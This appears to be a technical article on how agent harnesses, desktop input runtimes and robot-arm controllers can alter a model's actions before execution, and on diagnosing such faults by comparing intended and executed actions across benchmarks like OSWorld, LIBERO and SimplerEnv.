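# Detecting faults in agent scaffolding by comparing intended and executed actions

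## Where an action can change between the model and its environment

A large language model produces text, and other software must read that text and act on it to book a flight, edit a file or click a button. An AI agent combines a model working towards a goal over many steps with a program that carries out the model's actions and reports the results back to it. Developers call this program the harness, or the scaffold. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results.

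A tool call is the model's request for one action. The harness gives the model a written description of each available tool and the arguments it takes, and the model replies with a tool's name and a value for each argument. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

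An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a check that usually examines the state in which the agent leaves its environment. SWE-bench Verified takes bug reports from Python projects and runs each project's tests on the repaired code. WebArena, a set of browser tasks, checks the web page and the database behind it. OSWorld covers a whole desktop, and its scripts inspect files, settings and databases after the agent stops.

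An agent's benchmark score measures the harness and the model working together, as Anthropic points out, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on the same 50 OSWorld tasks through two harnesses. At low reasoning effort, it scored 61.8% through a direct connection to the provider's interface and 75.6% through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At medium effort, it scored 75.6% through the direct connection and 67.6% through Codex. These gaps may not involve any altered actions, because harnesses also differ in their prompts and in how much history they keep. But a harness can also pass the environment a different action from the one the model requested, and the resulting failure then looks like the model's.

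### The stages of a call

Suppose a coding agent on a Windows machine is testing a line of JavaScript. The model calls its shell tool with the command `node -e 'console.log("test")'`, which asks the Node.js interpreter to print the word "test". The call in this form, before any software has changed it, is the emitted call. It then goes through these stages:

1. The model generates the call as text, in a format that marks it off from ordinary prose.
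2. A parser, in the harness or at the model's provider, extracts the tool's name and the arguments.
3. The harness translates the parsed call into something the machine can execute. Here it starts PowerShell, a Windows shell, and passes it the command. For a mouse click it may have to convert coordinates that the model read off a shrunken screenshot into real desktop pixels.
4. The shell and the operating system start the program. PowerShell correctly removes the outer single quotes and writes the remainder into a command line for Node.js, but version 5.1 leaves the inner double quotes unprotected.
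5. The receiving program parses what arrives. Node.js treats the double quotes as delimiters, discards them and is left with `console.log(test)`, an instruction to print a variable named test.
6. The result travels back. No such variable exists, so Node.js returns an error, and the harness shows it to the model.

The model then receives an error about an undefined variable that it never wrote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this loss of quotes "quote consumption" in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*. They call each hand-over, where one side writes the call out and the next side parses it, a hop, and the sequence of hops the execution path. A shell command has five hops by their count: the harness writes out the tool's arguments, a wrapper hands the command to a shell, the shell parses it, the operating system's process interface passes the arguments on, and the target program parses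 them again. Each parser has its own rules about quotes, backslashes and line breaks, so text that is correct for one can mean something else to the next.

Information can also be lost on the way back from the environment to the model. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, describe a harness that truncates a long shell output, hiding a failed test that the model needed to see. They treat problems in both directions as one "intent-execution gap". Comparing intended and executed actions covers only the path from the model to the environment, so it can miss a correctly delivered call whose result is altered on the way back.

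### What counts as the intended action

To check whether an action changed, Yang and colleagues compare it with the intended action, which they define as what the emitted call denotes under the tool's description. For a tool with named arguments, this means the values bound to those arguments. For a shell command, it means the program to run, its arguments in order, the operators that join commands, the working directory, the standard input and any environment settings that matter to the task. Two texts can differ and still denote the same action, for instance when named arguments appear in a different order, so the comparison is between meanings rather than strings.

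Here, "intended" refers narrowly to the action the model requested, not to the user's goal. If a user wants old backups deleted but the model names the wrong folder, the harness deletes the folder the model named. The executed action doesn't match the user's goal, even though every program between the model and the disk worked correctly. Comparing executed actions with the user's goal would therefore report a scaffolding fault whenever the model made a mistake, making it impossible to distinguish model mistakes from scaffolding faults.

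The model's reasoning is also an unreliable guide to the action the harness received, because models often write one thing and do another. In a test by Aggarwal and colleagues, a model described a triple-click but emitted a double-click. They rightly counted this as a model error, since the harness had been given the double-click to execute. Models also depart from whole plans. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested models that wrote a plan and then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. A rule-based checker looked for the declared steps in the log, in order, and allowed extra actions in between. The share of runs that kept to the plan ranged from 12% (Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified) to 68% (DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena). The harness caused none of the departures, some of which were probably sensible reactions to what the agent found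 along the way.

The definition depends heavily on the tool's description. Gupta and colleagues mention a case where a model intends to replace one occurrence of a function call, but the harness silently replaces every match. If the description specifies a single replacement, the harness changed the action. If it specifies replacing all matches, the model chose the wrong tool or the wrong arguments. If it specifies neither, the call has no definite meaning, and the comparison can't determine whether the harness changed the action. Gupta and colleagues' own harness avoids this problem by rejecting an edit that matches in several places and giving feedback that helps the model write a more precise one.

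A path has what Yang and colleagues call intent-execution correspondence when every hop receives the intended action. In their notation, *a* is the intended action, *r*ᵢ is the action that the receiver at hop *i* parses, and the path corresponds when *r*ᵢ = *a* for every *i*. The first divergence is the first hop where *r*ᵢ ≠ *a*. In the JavaScript example, the shell parses the command as intended, and the first divergence occurs at the process interface.

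### Naming the error

A failed action can go wrong in the model, in the harness or in the machine, and Aggarwal and colleagues built their desktop tests to separate these:

- In a model error, the emitted call was already wrong.
- In a harness error, the model emitted a correct call and the harness turned it into a different action. One harness received a request to scroll down and scrolled up.
- In a runtime error, the harness translated the call correctly and the machine or its input tools carried it out wrongly. One input tool typed ">" when the request was for "<".

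A "model error" is one where the action first goes wrong in the model's output, though someone other than the model's developer may still be able to prevent it. Gupta and colleagues found that line numbers in a file view help most models, but Grok has trouble separating the numbers from the text beside them. If Grok then emits a garbled edit and the harness applies it as written, that is a model error, even though turning off line numbers would have prevented it.

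A change to a call is loud if the returned result contains an error flag or an error message about parsing or quoting, and silent if it contains neither. Loud changes can still mislead the model because the error message refers to the model's own text. The model may then rewrite a call that was correct.

### A constructed example: limit=5

In a constructed example, an agent has to find a customer's latest invoice in a company archive. Its search tool takes a query and a `limit`, the maximum number of records to return, which defaults to 100. The model emits a call with the query "Hartmann invoice" and `limit=5`. The harness was written for an earlier version of the tool, in which the `limit` argument had another name. It copies only the arguments it recognises, so it drops `limit`. The search service receives the query without a limit, applies its default and returns 100 records. Nothing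 raises an error. The log shows the call as the model emitted it, with `limit=5`, followed by a very long result. The model works through the records, picks an invoice that belongs to a different Hartmann, and fails the task.

Someone reading the log sees a sensible call, a long result and a wrong answer, and concludes that the model handles long results badly. It may have handled this one badly, but the model's call specified five records, and the harness dropped that argument. A team that acts on this diagnosis will work on long-document training while the harness keeps dropping the argument. Only a rerun with the argument restored can settle whether the model would have found the right invoice among five records.

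A careful reader could count the records and find 100 instead of five, but the log would not show whether the harness dropped the argument or the search service ignored it. The mismatch is easy to notice here because a number can be checked against a count. If the harness had dropped a filter such as `region="north"`, only someone who knew which customers live in the north could spot the fault.

Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's write-up of a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, describes a similar real case. A newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once Buleandra fixed the harness, much of the gain disappeared. The write-up does not describe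 the defect, so the harness may not have changed a call; it could instead have mishandled large results. The case does show that a harness fault can create a gap between two models' scores when only one of them encounters it.

### Right and wrong calls on intact and changed paths

Two things vary independently: whether the emitted call was right for the task, and whether it arrived unchanged.

| Emitted call | Path | What runs | What a benchmark score records |
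|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Intact | The intended action | A step towards success, correctly credited |
| Right | Changed | A different action, through a harness or runtime error | Usually a failure, which readers hold against the model |
| Wrong | Intact | The wrong action, as written | Usually a failure, and a fair one |
| Wrong | Changed | A different action, occasionally the right one | A success if the change happens to correct the call |

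When a harness corrects a wrong call, the score overstates the model's ability. Suppose the model calls the constructed search tool with the misspelled argument `limt=5`, and the harness treats it as `limit=5`. The tool returns five records and the task succeeds. Some harnesses make such corrections on purpose, and users may welcome them. But the score then includes work the harness did, and it may drop when the same model runs in a stricter harness. Correspondence fails here despite the good outcome, because it concerns whether the action was delivered faithfully, not whether it was wise.

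The two variables also need different evidence. To judge whether a call was right, a reviewer has to understand the task, and reviewers can disagree about the answer. Checking whether the call arrived unchanged does not require knowing what the user wanted.

### What scores and logs leave out

A check on the final state reduces the table's four rows to pass or fail. It fails both a correct call that the harness corrupted and a wrong call that the harness passed on unchanged. It also misses some changes entirely. If the archive holds only four Hartmann invoices, dropping `limit=5` does not affect the result, so the check cannot detect the fault until a task comes up where the limit matters.

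Some faults can be found by reading the log of a run, which researchers call its trajectory. It contains the model's messages, its calls and the results it got back. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a strong case for reading logs in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service benchmark, including contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions and errors in the database or the grading. When those tasks were excluded, the average share of tasks that an agent solves five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Faults of this type can be found because they leave evidence in the log and the task materials. For example, a reader can compare the policy with the expected answer and see that they conflict.

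When a call is changed on its way to the environment, there is usually no such pair to compare. An ordinary log records the call where it enters the harness and the result where it comes out, but not what each hop received in between. Yang and colleagues tested how well failures can be diagnosed from such logs. They used 102 failed calls from developers' real working sessions, all with an error message and a cause on which two human annotators had agreed. The reference labels attributed 56 of the failures to the path between the model and its environment. Qwen2.5-72B, reading each log in one pass with a published method for attributing failures, attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model and correctly identified none of the 56. Qwen2.5-72B is old by the standards of 2026, and a stronger model would probably attribute more failures to the path, but there would still be little evidence to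 check those attributions against unless someone had also recorded what arrived at the receiving end.

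## Desktop agents: recording the clicks and keys that arrive

A desktop agent looks at screenshots and acts with a mouse and keyboard. Its actions are unusually easy to observe where they arrive, because any program with a window can record the clicks and keystrokes that reach it. Aggarwal and colleagues used this to build CUA-AutoDebug, a test suite for these agents, which they call "computer-use agents". They wanted to be sure that input worked the same way on all the virtual machines where they were comparing agents' speed.

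### How the test works

The suite uses a desktop application that the testers control to record the mouse and keyboard events it receives, including typed text and modifier keys such as Ctrl and Shift. The suite compares this record with the requested input. It also checks the resulting state to confirm that clicks reached their targets, drags moved the objects, and typed text matches the requested string. The operating system handles some shortcuts itself and never passes them to an application, so the suite records these events earlier in the input path.

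Aggarwal and colleagues first test without a model, sending predefined actions directly to the runtime, the layer that produces mouse and keyboard input on the virtual machine. Because the actions are predefined, the testers know exactly what should arrive, and a mismatch can't be caused by a model or its harness.

The testers then give a model a short instruction through its harness, such as to click a coloured square, and compare the model's response, the action the harness executed and the input the application received. The task is simple enough to leave little doubt about which call was right, so the comparison can separate model errors from harness errors. Because the testers have already tested the runtime on its own, they can also recognise a fault that comes from the input tools.

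### Eleven keyboard failures in the runtime

The runtime catalogue has 100 cases. Some test a single mouse or keyboard action, such as a drag or a typed string, and others chain several actions together. The action interface under test did not support six of the cases. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the other 94 five times each. They sent commands over SSH to PyAutoGUI, a Python library that generates mouse and keyboard events. Eighty-three cases passed and 11 failed.

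| Kind of failure | Cases | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell expansion | 1 | A shell variable, meant as literal text, arrived as a path | A command shell interpreted the text on the way |
| Shifted symbol | 1 | "<" arrived as ">" | Wrong mapping from the symbol to a key and modifier |
| Unicode text | 5 | Accented characters disappeared | The key map had no entry for them |
| Named keys | 4 | Keypad Enter and Menu produced no key event; text typed after Caps Lock stayed lowercase | Missing translation of the key's name; omitted key press |

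All eleven failures involve the keyboard, and most of them come from the way input tools imitate one. A keyboard sends key presses rather than characters, so the tool has to look up which key produces a character and whether to hold Shift. If the lookup table has no entry for "ü", the tool has no key to press, and "Müller" arrives as "Mller". The "<" failure comes from a wrong entry. On some keyboard layouts, one key types "<" by itself and ">" with Shift, so a tool that wrongly adds Shift types ">" instead.

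The shell-expansion failure came from sending the text inside a command, not from the keys. A shell replaced the variable with its value, so an agent asked to write `$HOME` in a document could end up writing the path of a home directory.

A single wrong character can destroy data. Suppose an agent types `sort < names.txt` into a terminal to print a list of names in order. If ">" arrives instead of "<", the shell empties `names.txt` so that it can write the output of `sort` there. The log still shows the harmless command that the model requested. An attentive model or reader could notice the altered command in the next screenshot, but the file would already be empty.

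Eleven of the 94 cases failed, or about 12%, but this isn't the share of actions that go wrong in ordinary use. The catalogue counts an accented character the same as a left click, and agents click far more often than they press the Menu key. An agent filling in English web forms might never trigger these faults, while one writing letters in German would trigger them constantly.

Aggarwal and colleagues corrected their runtime so that it sent text literally, mapped key names and modifiers explicitly, and supported characters missing from the default keyboard map. The corrected runtime passed all 470 runs. They made these repairs in their own runtime, which uses the virtual-machine software QEMU, so other systems that send commands through SSH and PyAutoGUI may still have the faults. PyAutoGUI is widely used. For example, models in the OSWorld benchmark operate the machine by writing PyAutoGUI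 code, according to Epoch AI. OSWorld's own setup may or may not have the same faults, since its commands may reach the library by a different route.

### Correct calls that the harness changed

In the tests with a model, Aggarwal and colleagues found harnesses that altered correct calls. A Gemini model issued a call to scroll down five wheel clicks, but its harness scrolled up 600. The harness had reversed the direction and treated a fallback distance in pixels as a number of wheel clicks. On most pages, scrolling up 600 clicks goes to the top. If the page is already at the top, nothing moves, and someone reading the log could easily conclude that the model doesn't understand the page.

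The Gemini harness also typed the names of some keys, such as F5 and Page Down, instead of pressing them. If the cursor is in a document, this edits the user's file, and a check on the final state may fail the model for the harness's error.

The harness for Qwen3.5 had different faults. It did nothing when the model requested a middle-click, and on a Ctrl-click it released Ctrl before clicking. In a file manager, a plain click usually replaces the selection instead of adding to it, so an agent trying to move three files could move only the last one. When the model sent several calls in one response, such as a pointer move followed by a scroll, the harness executed the first and silently discarded the rest.

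These results do not show that Google's or Alibaba's own products contain the same errors. Aggarwal and colleagues connected each model's public reference agent, or its native interface, to their shared desktop interface, and they don't specify which side introduced each fault. They also list examples rather than counts, so we can't estimate from their results how common harness errors are.

The discarded calls are the easiest of these faults to prevent, because a provider can detect an unanswered call. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for its desktop toolset, requires the harness to return a result for every call in a response. If one is missing, the next request fails with an error, so a harness that reads only the first call stops working almost immediately. But the rule doesn't ensure that the action took place. For most actions a short text such as "OK" is enough, so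 a harness could satisfy the rule by returning "OK" for a scroll it never performed.

Tool design can also prevent some errors. In Anthropic's toolset, the model can specify modifier keys to hold during a click, so it can send "click with Ctrl held" as one call instead of using separate calls to press and release the key. The harness can still fail to apply the modifier.

### A model error: the triple-click that was a double-click

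By contrast, when a model described a triple-click but emitted a double-click, the error came from the model, not the harness. In many text editors, a double-click selects a word and a triple-click selects a whole line or paragraph, so this error can change what an agent deletes.

A tester who compared the model's description with the screen would have blamed the harness. Some automatic reviewers make the opposite mistake and approve a bad action because the description sounds right. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, trained a second model, the critic, to check the emitted coordinates directly. Before the action runs, their system draws a marker on the screenshot where the click would land, and the critic identifies what lies under it. If the agent describes a click on a folder but gives coordinates in empty space beside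 it, the critic can reject the action.

With this critic, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on a set of browser tasks rose from 30.5% to 45.5%. The critic also keeps a summary of what the agent has already done, so not all of the gain comes from checking coordinates. The critic catches bad coordinates from the model, but it would miss a correct click that the harness later misplaces, because Lee and colleagues place the marker where the model asked to click. In an ordinary log, both faults can look the same, with the agent trying to click a button and nothing happening. Recording the input that arrives catches the misplaced click.

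### Coordinates read off a smaller screenshot

Harnesses often shrink screenshots before sending them to a model, which creates an opportunity for good coordinates to go astray. In a constructed example, the desktop is 1920 × 1080 pixels, and the harness sends the model a 1280 × 720 screenshot. The model sees a Save button at (900, 400), counting from the top-left corner, and clicks there. To hit the button, the harness has to multiply each coordinate by the ratio of the screen size to the screenshot size:

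- *x* = 900 × (1920 / 1280) = 1350
- *y* = 400 × (1080 / 720) = 600

If the harness skips this step, it clicks at (900, 400) on the real screen, 450 pixels too far left and 200 too high. Here the harness has to change the numbers to preserve the action, so directly comparing the emitted and executed numbers would flag the correct harness and pass the broken one. The comparison has to treat the tool's coordinates as positions in the screenshot.

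Without rescaling, every click in this example falls short by a third of the target's distance from the top-left corner, both across and down. A menu button centred at (90, 45) on the real screen appears at (60, 30) in the screenshot, so the click misses the centre by 30 pixels across and 15 down and may still hit the button. The agent can then open the File menu but miss everything in the lower right, which looks like a model that is good with menus and bad with dialog boxes.

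If an application records where clicks land, two test clicks far apart are enough to identify the fault. On each axis, the received position should equal the emitted position times a scale, plus a shift. Here the correct scale is 1.5 and the correct shift is zero. One click is not enough, because a wrong scale and a wrong shift can move it to the same position. If clicks emitted at (100, 100) and (900, 400) arrive at those same positions, the scale is 1 and the harness did not convert the coordinates. If they arrive at (150, 130) and (1350, 580), the scale is right but both clicks land 20 pixels too high, which points to a different fault.

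Scaling faults are well documented, but mostly in advice to developers, not in measurements. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes a mismatch between the image the model sees and the coordinate space the harness expects as the "primary cause of click inaccuracy at high resolutions". It warns that if a developer forgets to scale coordinates back, every click will be off. Anthropic reports that oversized screenshots significantly reduce accuracy, but it gives no figure and doesn't estimate how many harnesses have the problem. CUA-AutoDebug's published list of harness faults includes no scaling error, although some of the harnesses Aggarwal and colleagues tested have to convert coordinates because they resize screenshots or use coordinates relative to the screen's size.

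On a Mac, the error can go the other way. Screenshots often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the pointer's coordinate system, so a harness has to halve the model's coordinates. If it doesn't, clicks land too far right and too low, and many fall outside the screen. Anthropic's sample code rejects coordinates outside the display, which would catch those clicks but not the unscaled (900, 400) in the constructed example, because that is a valid position on a 1920 × 1080 screen.

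A mismatch can also begin before the model acts. In earlier versions of Anthropic's tool, the developer declared a display size, and the provider silently shrank any image over its limit, which was 1.15 million pixels for the Claude 4.6 models. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot has about 2.07 million pixels, so it would shrink to roughly 1430 × 804. If the model locates the Save button in this smaller image, it outputs about (1005, 447). The harness applies those coordinates to the full 1920 × 1080 screen, so the click misses the button.

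CUA-AutoDebug's comparison of the call with the received input would find nothing wrong in this case. The call specified the wrong pixel under the tool's description, so it counts as a model error under the definitions used here, even though resizing outside the model caused it. The harness developer can prevent this error by shrinking screenshots properly before sending them. Anthropic's newer toolset, dated August 2026, rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them, so the developer gets an error message. The toolset can't detect a harness that shrinks the screenshot correctly but doesn't scale the click back up.

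### The unmeasured effect on scores

Aggarwal and colleagues report no benchmark scores from before and after their repairs. Their only before-and-after figure for a harness comes from the scroll-direction test, where all six repetitions failed before the correction and all six passed afterwards. That test does not measure how many OSWorld tasks would have failed because of the reversed scroll.

A broken action may do little harm, because models can work around it. For applications where scrolling has no effect, Anthropic suggests keyboard alternatives such as Page Down. That advice would not have helped the Gemini model, since its harness typed "Page Down" as text, but the model could still have dragged the scrollbar. Workarounds take extra steps, so a harness fault could slow the agent without changing its score.

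The experiment would need fairly few runs. The OSWorld selection in *CUA-Speedrun* has 50 tasks, so each is worth two points. GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort got the same score in all five runs on each of 48 tasks, and its average score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With a model this consistent, running the same tasks through the faulty and the corrected harness should reveal a fault that makes more than one or two tasks fail. A less consistent model would require more runs.

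The score differences in the paper are poor evidence for the effect of these faults, because Aggarwal and colleagues checked all their agents by hand and with CUA-AutoDebug on representative tasks. The gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's scores with Codex and with the direct connection therefore remained after these checks, and probably has another cause.

Repeated failures in a log are also weak evidence of a harness fault. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% at low reasoning effort and 57.6% at medium. At low effort, it kept trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations instead of the text-entry action. On its own, a log of these failed keystrokes can look like the result of a broken keyboard map. But the harness was the same at both settings, so Aggarwal and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference to the model's choices.

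### What a catalogue of known actions cannot cover

The 470 successful runs show that the corrected runtime handles 94 particular cases. Those cases also guided the repairs, so passing them is weaker evidence that the runtime handles untested inputs, such as a rare symbol or an unusual keyboard layout. Any catalogue can cover only a sample of the possible strings, key combinations and screen positions, because their number is effectively unlimited.

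Some actions a model can request have no counterpart in the interface that executes them. The interface in *CUA-Speedrun* scrolls only up and down, while Anthropic's toolset also lets Claude scroll left and right. A harness connecting them has to reject a sideways scroll or convert it into another action. The runtime test excluded the six cases its interface did not support, so it can't show how a harness handles them.

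A catalogue also goes out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 toolset added an optional `repeat` count to the key-press action, so Claude can press Tab four times with one call. Anthropic warns that an older handler that ignores unknown fields will press the key once. The agent would then type into the wrong form field, and no error would be reported. A test suite written for the old version would still pass, because it contains no call with `repeat`. Whenever the tool's description changes, developers would have to add new cases as well as rerun the old ones.

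The test application also differs from the software that agents use. Aggarwal and colleagues check that screenshots match its state, but a real application may need a moment to open a menu or dialog. Most desktop runtimes happen to hide this delay because they take two to three seconds to return a screenshot. When Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster version that took 2 to 28 milliseconds, the screenshot sometimes arrived before the application had reacted. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As dialog, but the dialog was missing from the screenshot it received. It appeared only in the next screenshot, which the model requested 5.8 seconds later. The input had arrived correctly, so comparing clicks and keys could not reveal the problem. Yet tasks took longer with the faster system, averaging 99.0 seconds across five runs, compared with 89.5 seconds for the ordinary one.

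## Robot policies: action numbers read under the wrong convention

Models that control robot arms usually output only a short list of numbers, whereas a desktop agent's call names its action, such as a click or a scroll. If the software that receives the list interprets the numbers under the wrong convention, the arm makes a different movement from the one the model specified, often without any error message.

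Researchers call such a model a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes camera images, a written instruction and often the arm's current pose, and it outputs one movement or a short sequence of movements, called a chunk. *CogACT* (2024), which introduced one of these models, writes a movement as seven numbers:

(Δx, Δy, Δz, Δφ, Δθ, Δψ, g)

The first three action numbers shift the gripper in space, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. Some VLAs emit these numbers as text tokens. *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range of each number into 256 bins and gives each bin its own token, so the harness has to turn the tokens back into numbers before the arm can move.

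### What the numbers leave out

The CogACT numbers are increments, which specify how far the arm should move from its current position. Other VLAs emit absolute targets, which specify where the arm should end up. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, compared the two on real arms, and increments generally did better. With one type of model, the average progress score was 89.6 for increments and 69.0 for absolute targets. But they found no consensus in the field and complain that published results often depend on undocumented control choices.

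Other conventions vary too:

- **Units.** Many models output numbers between −1 and 1, which software then converts to physical units. The controller in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) multiplies positions by 0.05 m and rotations by 0.5 radians, so an output of 0.2 shifts the gripper by 1 cm.
- **Gripper.** CogACT uses 0 and 1 for the gripper's two states, while the controller with the 0.05 m scale uses −1 and +1. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, six of the numbers are increments and the gripper number is an absolute target. Seven zeros look like an instruction to do nothing, but they open the fingers part-way.
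- **Order.** The same place in the list can hold the gripper's width for an arm with six joints and a wrist joint for an arm with seven, as *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) points out.

A VLA learns its action convention from the movements in its training data and doesn't normally read a tool description that specifies one. The intended action is therefore what the numbers mean under the learned convention. Applying a different convention is a harness error, even if the harness follows its own documentation.

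### A constructed example: 0.43 m or 1.66 m

A model controls an arm whose gripper is 0.40 m from the arm's base. To move the gripper 3 cm further out in three steps, the model outputs absolute targets of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 m. A controller that expects absolute targets uses each number as the new target, *x*ₜ = *a*ₜ. A controller that expects increments adds each number to the previous target, *x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₁ + *a*ₜ. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses this second form for its incremental controllers.

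| Step | Number emitted | Target if read as absolute | Target if read as an increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 m | 0.40 + 0.41 = 0.81 m |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 m | 0.81 + 0.42 = 1.23 m |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 m | 1.23 + 0.43 = 1.66 m |

Under the wrong convention, the commanded position is 1.23 m too far out, beyond the reach of most tabletop arms. All three numbers are valid, so a format check would pass them.

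The error is less obvious if the controller also rescales its input. With the 0.05 m scale, the same three numbers add only 6.3 cm, and the gripper ends at 0.463 m instead of 0.43 m. Someone watching the arm overshoot a cup by about 3 cm could easily mistake this for inaccurate output from the model.

Two systems can also both use increments but measure them from different starting points. Feng and colleagues distinguish between increments measured from the previous step and increments measured from the start of the chunk. Measured from the start of the chunk, the increments in the example are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 m. A controller that treats them as step-to-step increments adds them up and ends at 0.46 m. The error grows with the length of the chunk. For ten steps of 1 cm, the controller would command 55 cm of movement instead of 10 cm.

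### Zero per cent success in vla-eval

In March 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released vla-eval, an open-source harness that runs many VLAs on many simulated benchmarks. To check it, the developers reran published models from six codebases on three benchmarks and compared the results with the published scores. When the harness read absolute targets as increments, the success rate was 0%.

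The *X-VLA SimplerEnv Guide* for LoongForge, another toolkit that runs such evaluations, describes the same fault. The X-VLA model emits absolute targets, but the standard version of SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, accepts only increments for the WidowX arm. X-VLA's developers used a modified copy that accepts absolute targets, so a user who installs the standard version can't run the same evaluation.

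If that user's configuration specifies the missing absolute mode, the program stops with an error before the evaluation begins, and the user notices within seconds. If the configuration falls back to the incremental mode, the evaluation runs without an error, but the arm flies out on the first step and success stays at zero. This failure can go unnoticed for hundreds of steps.

LoongForge gives little before-and-after evidence. A block-stacking run was still failing at step 120 before the patch, and one episode succeeded in 55 steps afterwards. One success can't establish a success rate, but it shows that the model's action numbers were good enough for the robot to stack the block once the controller interpreted them correctly.

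The fault can also come from a default setting. Hugging Face's *LIBERO*, a guide to running a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, warns users to match the control mode to their model. The default mode reads actions as increments. Hugging Face's example command for X-VLA changes the mode to absolute targets, so a user who omits that setting runs the model in the wrong mode.

Basic software tests don't help much in detecting this fault. Ai2's *v0.1.0*, a page of vla-eval release notes, includes the log of an earlier test in which all 13 benchmarks passed, 12 of them with a success rate of 0%. The zeros were harmless because the test used a stand-in model and checked only that the programs could run together, but a harness that misreads every action could also pass it.

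### Changed actions and changed inputs

Some of the other mismatches in vla-eval lowered scores without changing any action after the model output it. They gave the model wrong information about the robot, so it output different numbers.

| Mismatch | Success rate | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute targets read as increments | 0% under the wrong reading | The action |
| Wrong source for the arm's state, X-VLA | Fell from 97.8% to 42% | The model's input |
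| Wrong rotation conversion, LIBERO-Goal | Fell from 97% to 83% | Probably the model's input |
| Wrong rotation conversion, LIBERO-Long | Fell from 95% to 56% | Probably the model's input |
| Several problems with GR00T on SimplerEnv | Rose from 0% to 59.7% after patches | Inputs and scoring, possibly actions |

The "state" is the arm's reading of its own pose. X-VLA received this reading from the wrong source, so the fault was in its input.

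It is harder to tell whether the rotation conversion applied to the state or the action, because both contain three rotation numbers. LIBERO's state describes the gripper's orientation as a single turn around one axis, according to Hugging Face, and a harness has to supply it in that format. A wrong conversion there would give the model the wrong gripper orientation. This may explain the larger drop on LIBERO-Long, where longer tasks give such an error more chances to ruin a run.

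Reading a rotation under the wrong convention can also change the action. X-VLA's evaluation code describes an orientation by Euler angles, which are three successive turns around different axes. SimplerEnv's unused code for absolute targets would have read the same numbers as a single turn around one axis. LoongForge warns that the gripper would then reach roughly the right place with its wrist twisted.

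This matters more for large turns than for small ones. For turns of 90° around *x* and 90° around *y*, written (90°, 90°, 0°), the two readings produce orientations about 62° apart. For (3°, 3°, 0°), they differ by less than a tenth of a degree. The mix-up can therefore ruin absolute targets while barely affecting small increments. LIBERO's actions are increments by default, so if its fault was a mix-up of this type, it was more likely on the input side. Other conversion mistakes, such as swapping two axes, would matter in either place.

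GR00T, a model from NVIDIA, is the least clear case. Ai2's listed fixes for it include removing an image overlay, giving the arm's pose relative to its base, and changing how the harness counts success. They also include new rotation code, which could affect inputs or actions. The rise from 0% to 59.7% therefore doesn't measure how much harm a misread action does.

The patched GR00T score is still 8 points below the published one. Another model, DB-CogACT, also scored 6 points below its published result on SimplerEnv, while every reproduction on LIBERO came within about 2 points of its published score. The SimplerEnv gaps may come from an undiscovered fault in how vla-eval runs the benchmark, or from a difference in the models or the test procedure, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

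### Comparing intermediate values with a reference

To find such faults, vla-eval's developers compared intermediate values in their harness with those in a reference implementation, a program that already runs the model correctly. In outline, the comparison works like this:

1. Both programs receive the same camera image, instruction and arm pose.
2. The tester compares the inputs just before they enter the model, including the resized image and the state.
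3. The tester compares the model's raw outputs. Some VLAs use random numbers to generate an action, so both programs need the same random seed.
4. The tester compares the outputs after conversion to physical units, and then the targets that the two controllers compute.

The first difference shows where to look for the fault. If the inputs differ, the fault is in what the model receives. If the inputs and raw outputs match but the controllers' targets differ, the harness has changed the action. In the constructed example, both models emit 0.41, but one controller computes a target of 0.41 m and the other 0.81 m. One step is enough to find this fault. Later steps are less useful because the arms are then in different places and almost every value differs.

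The method depends on a trustworthy reference. For X-VLA on SimplerEnv, the right reference was the modified copy, because the standard version couldn't accept the model's actions. A reference that reproduces the published score is more credible, though small faults may not noticeably change the score.

A mistake that both programs share also goes unnoticed, which is a real risk because they often run the same simulator. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one LIBERO task, changing the version of the physics simulator MuJoCo raised a model's success rate from 62% to 88%, because the two versions rendered different images. If a harness and a reference both used the wrong version, they would match at every stage.

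A developer without a reference can compare declared conventions for the model and the benchmark. Since April 2026, vla-eval has required a declaration of dimensions, rotation format and coordinate frame for each, and it compares the two declarations before a run starts. This catches conflicting declarations, but it can approve a broken pair if someone labels a model's rotation format wrongly.

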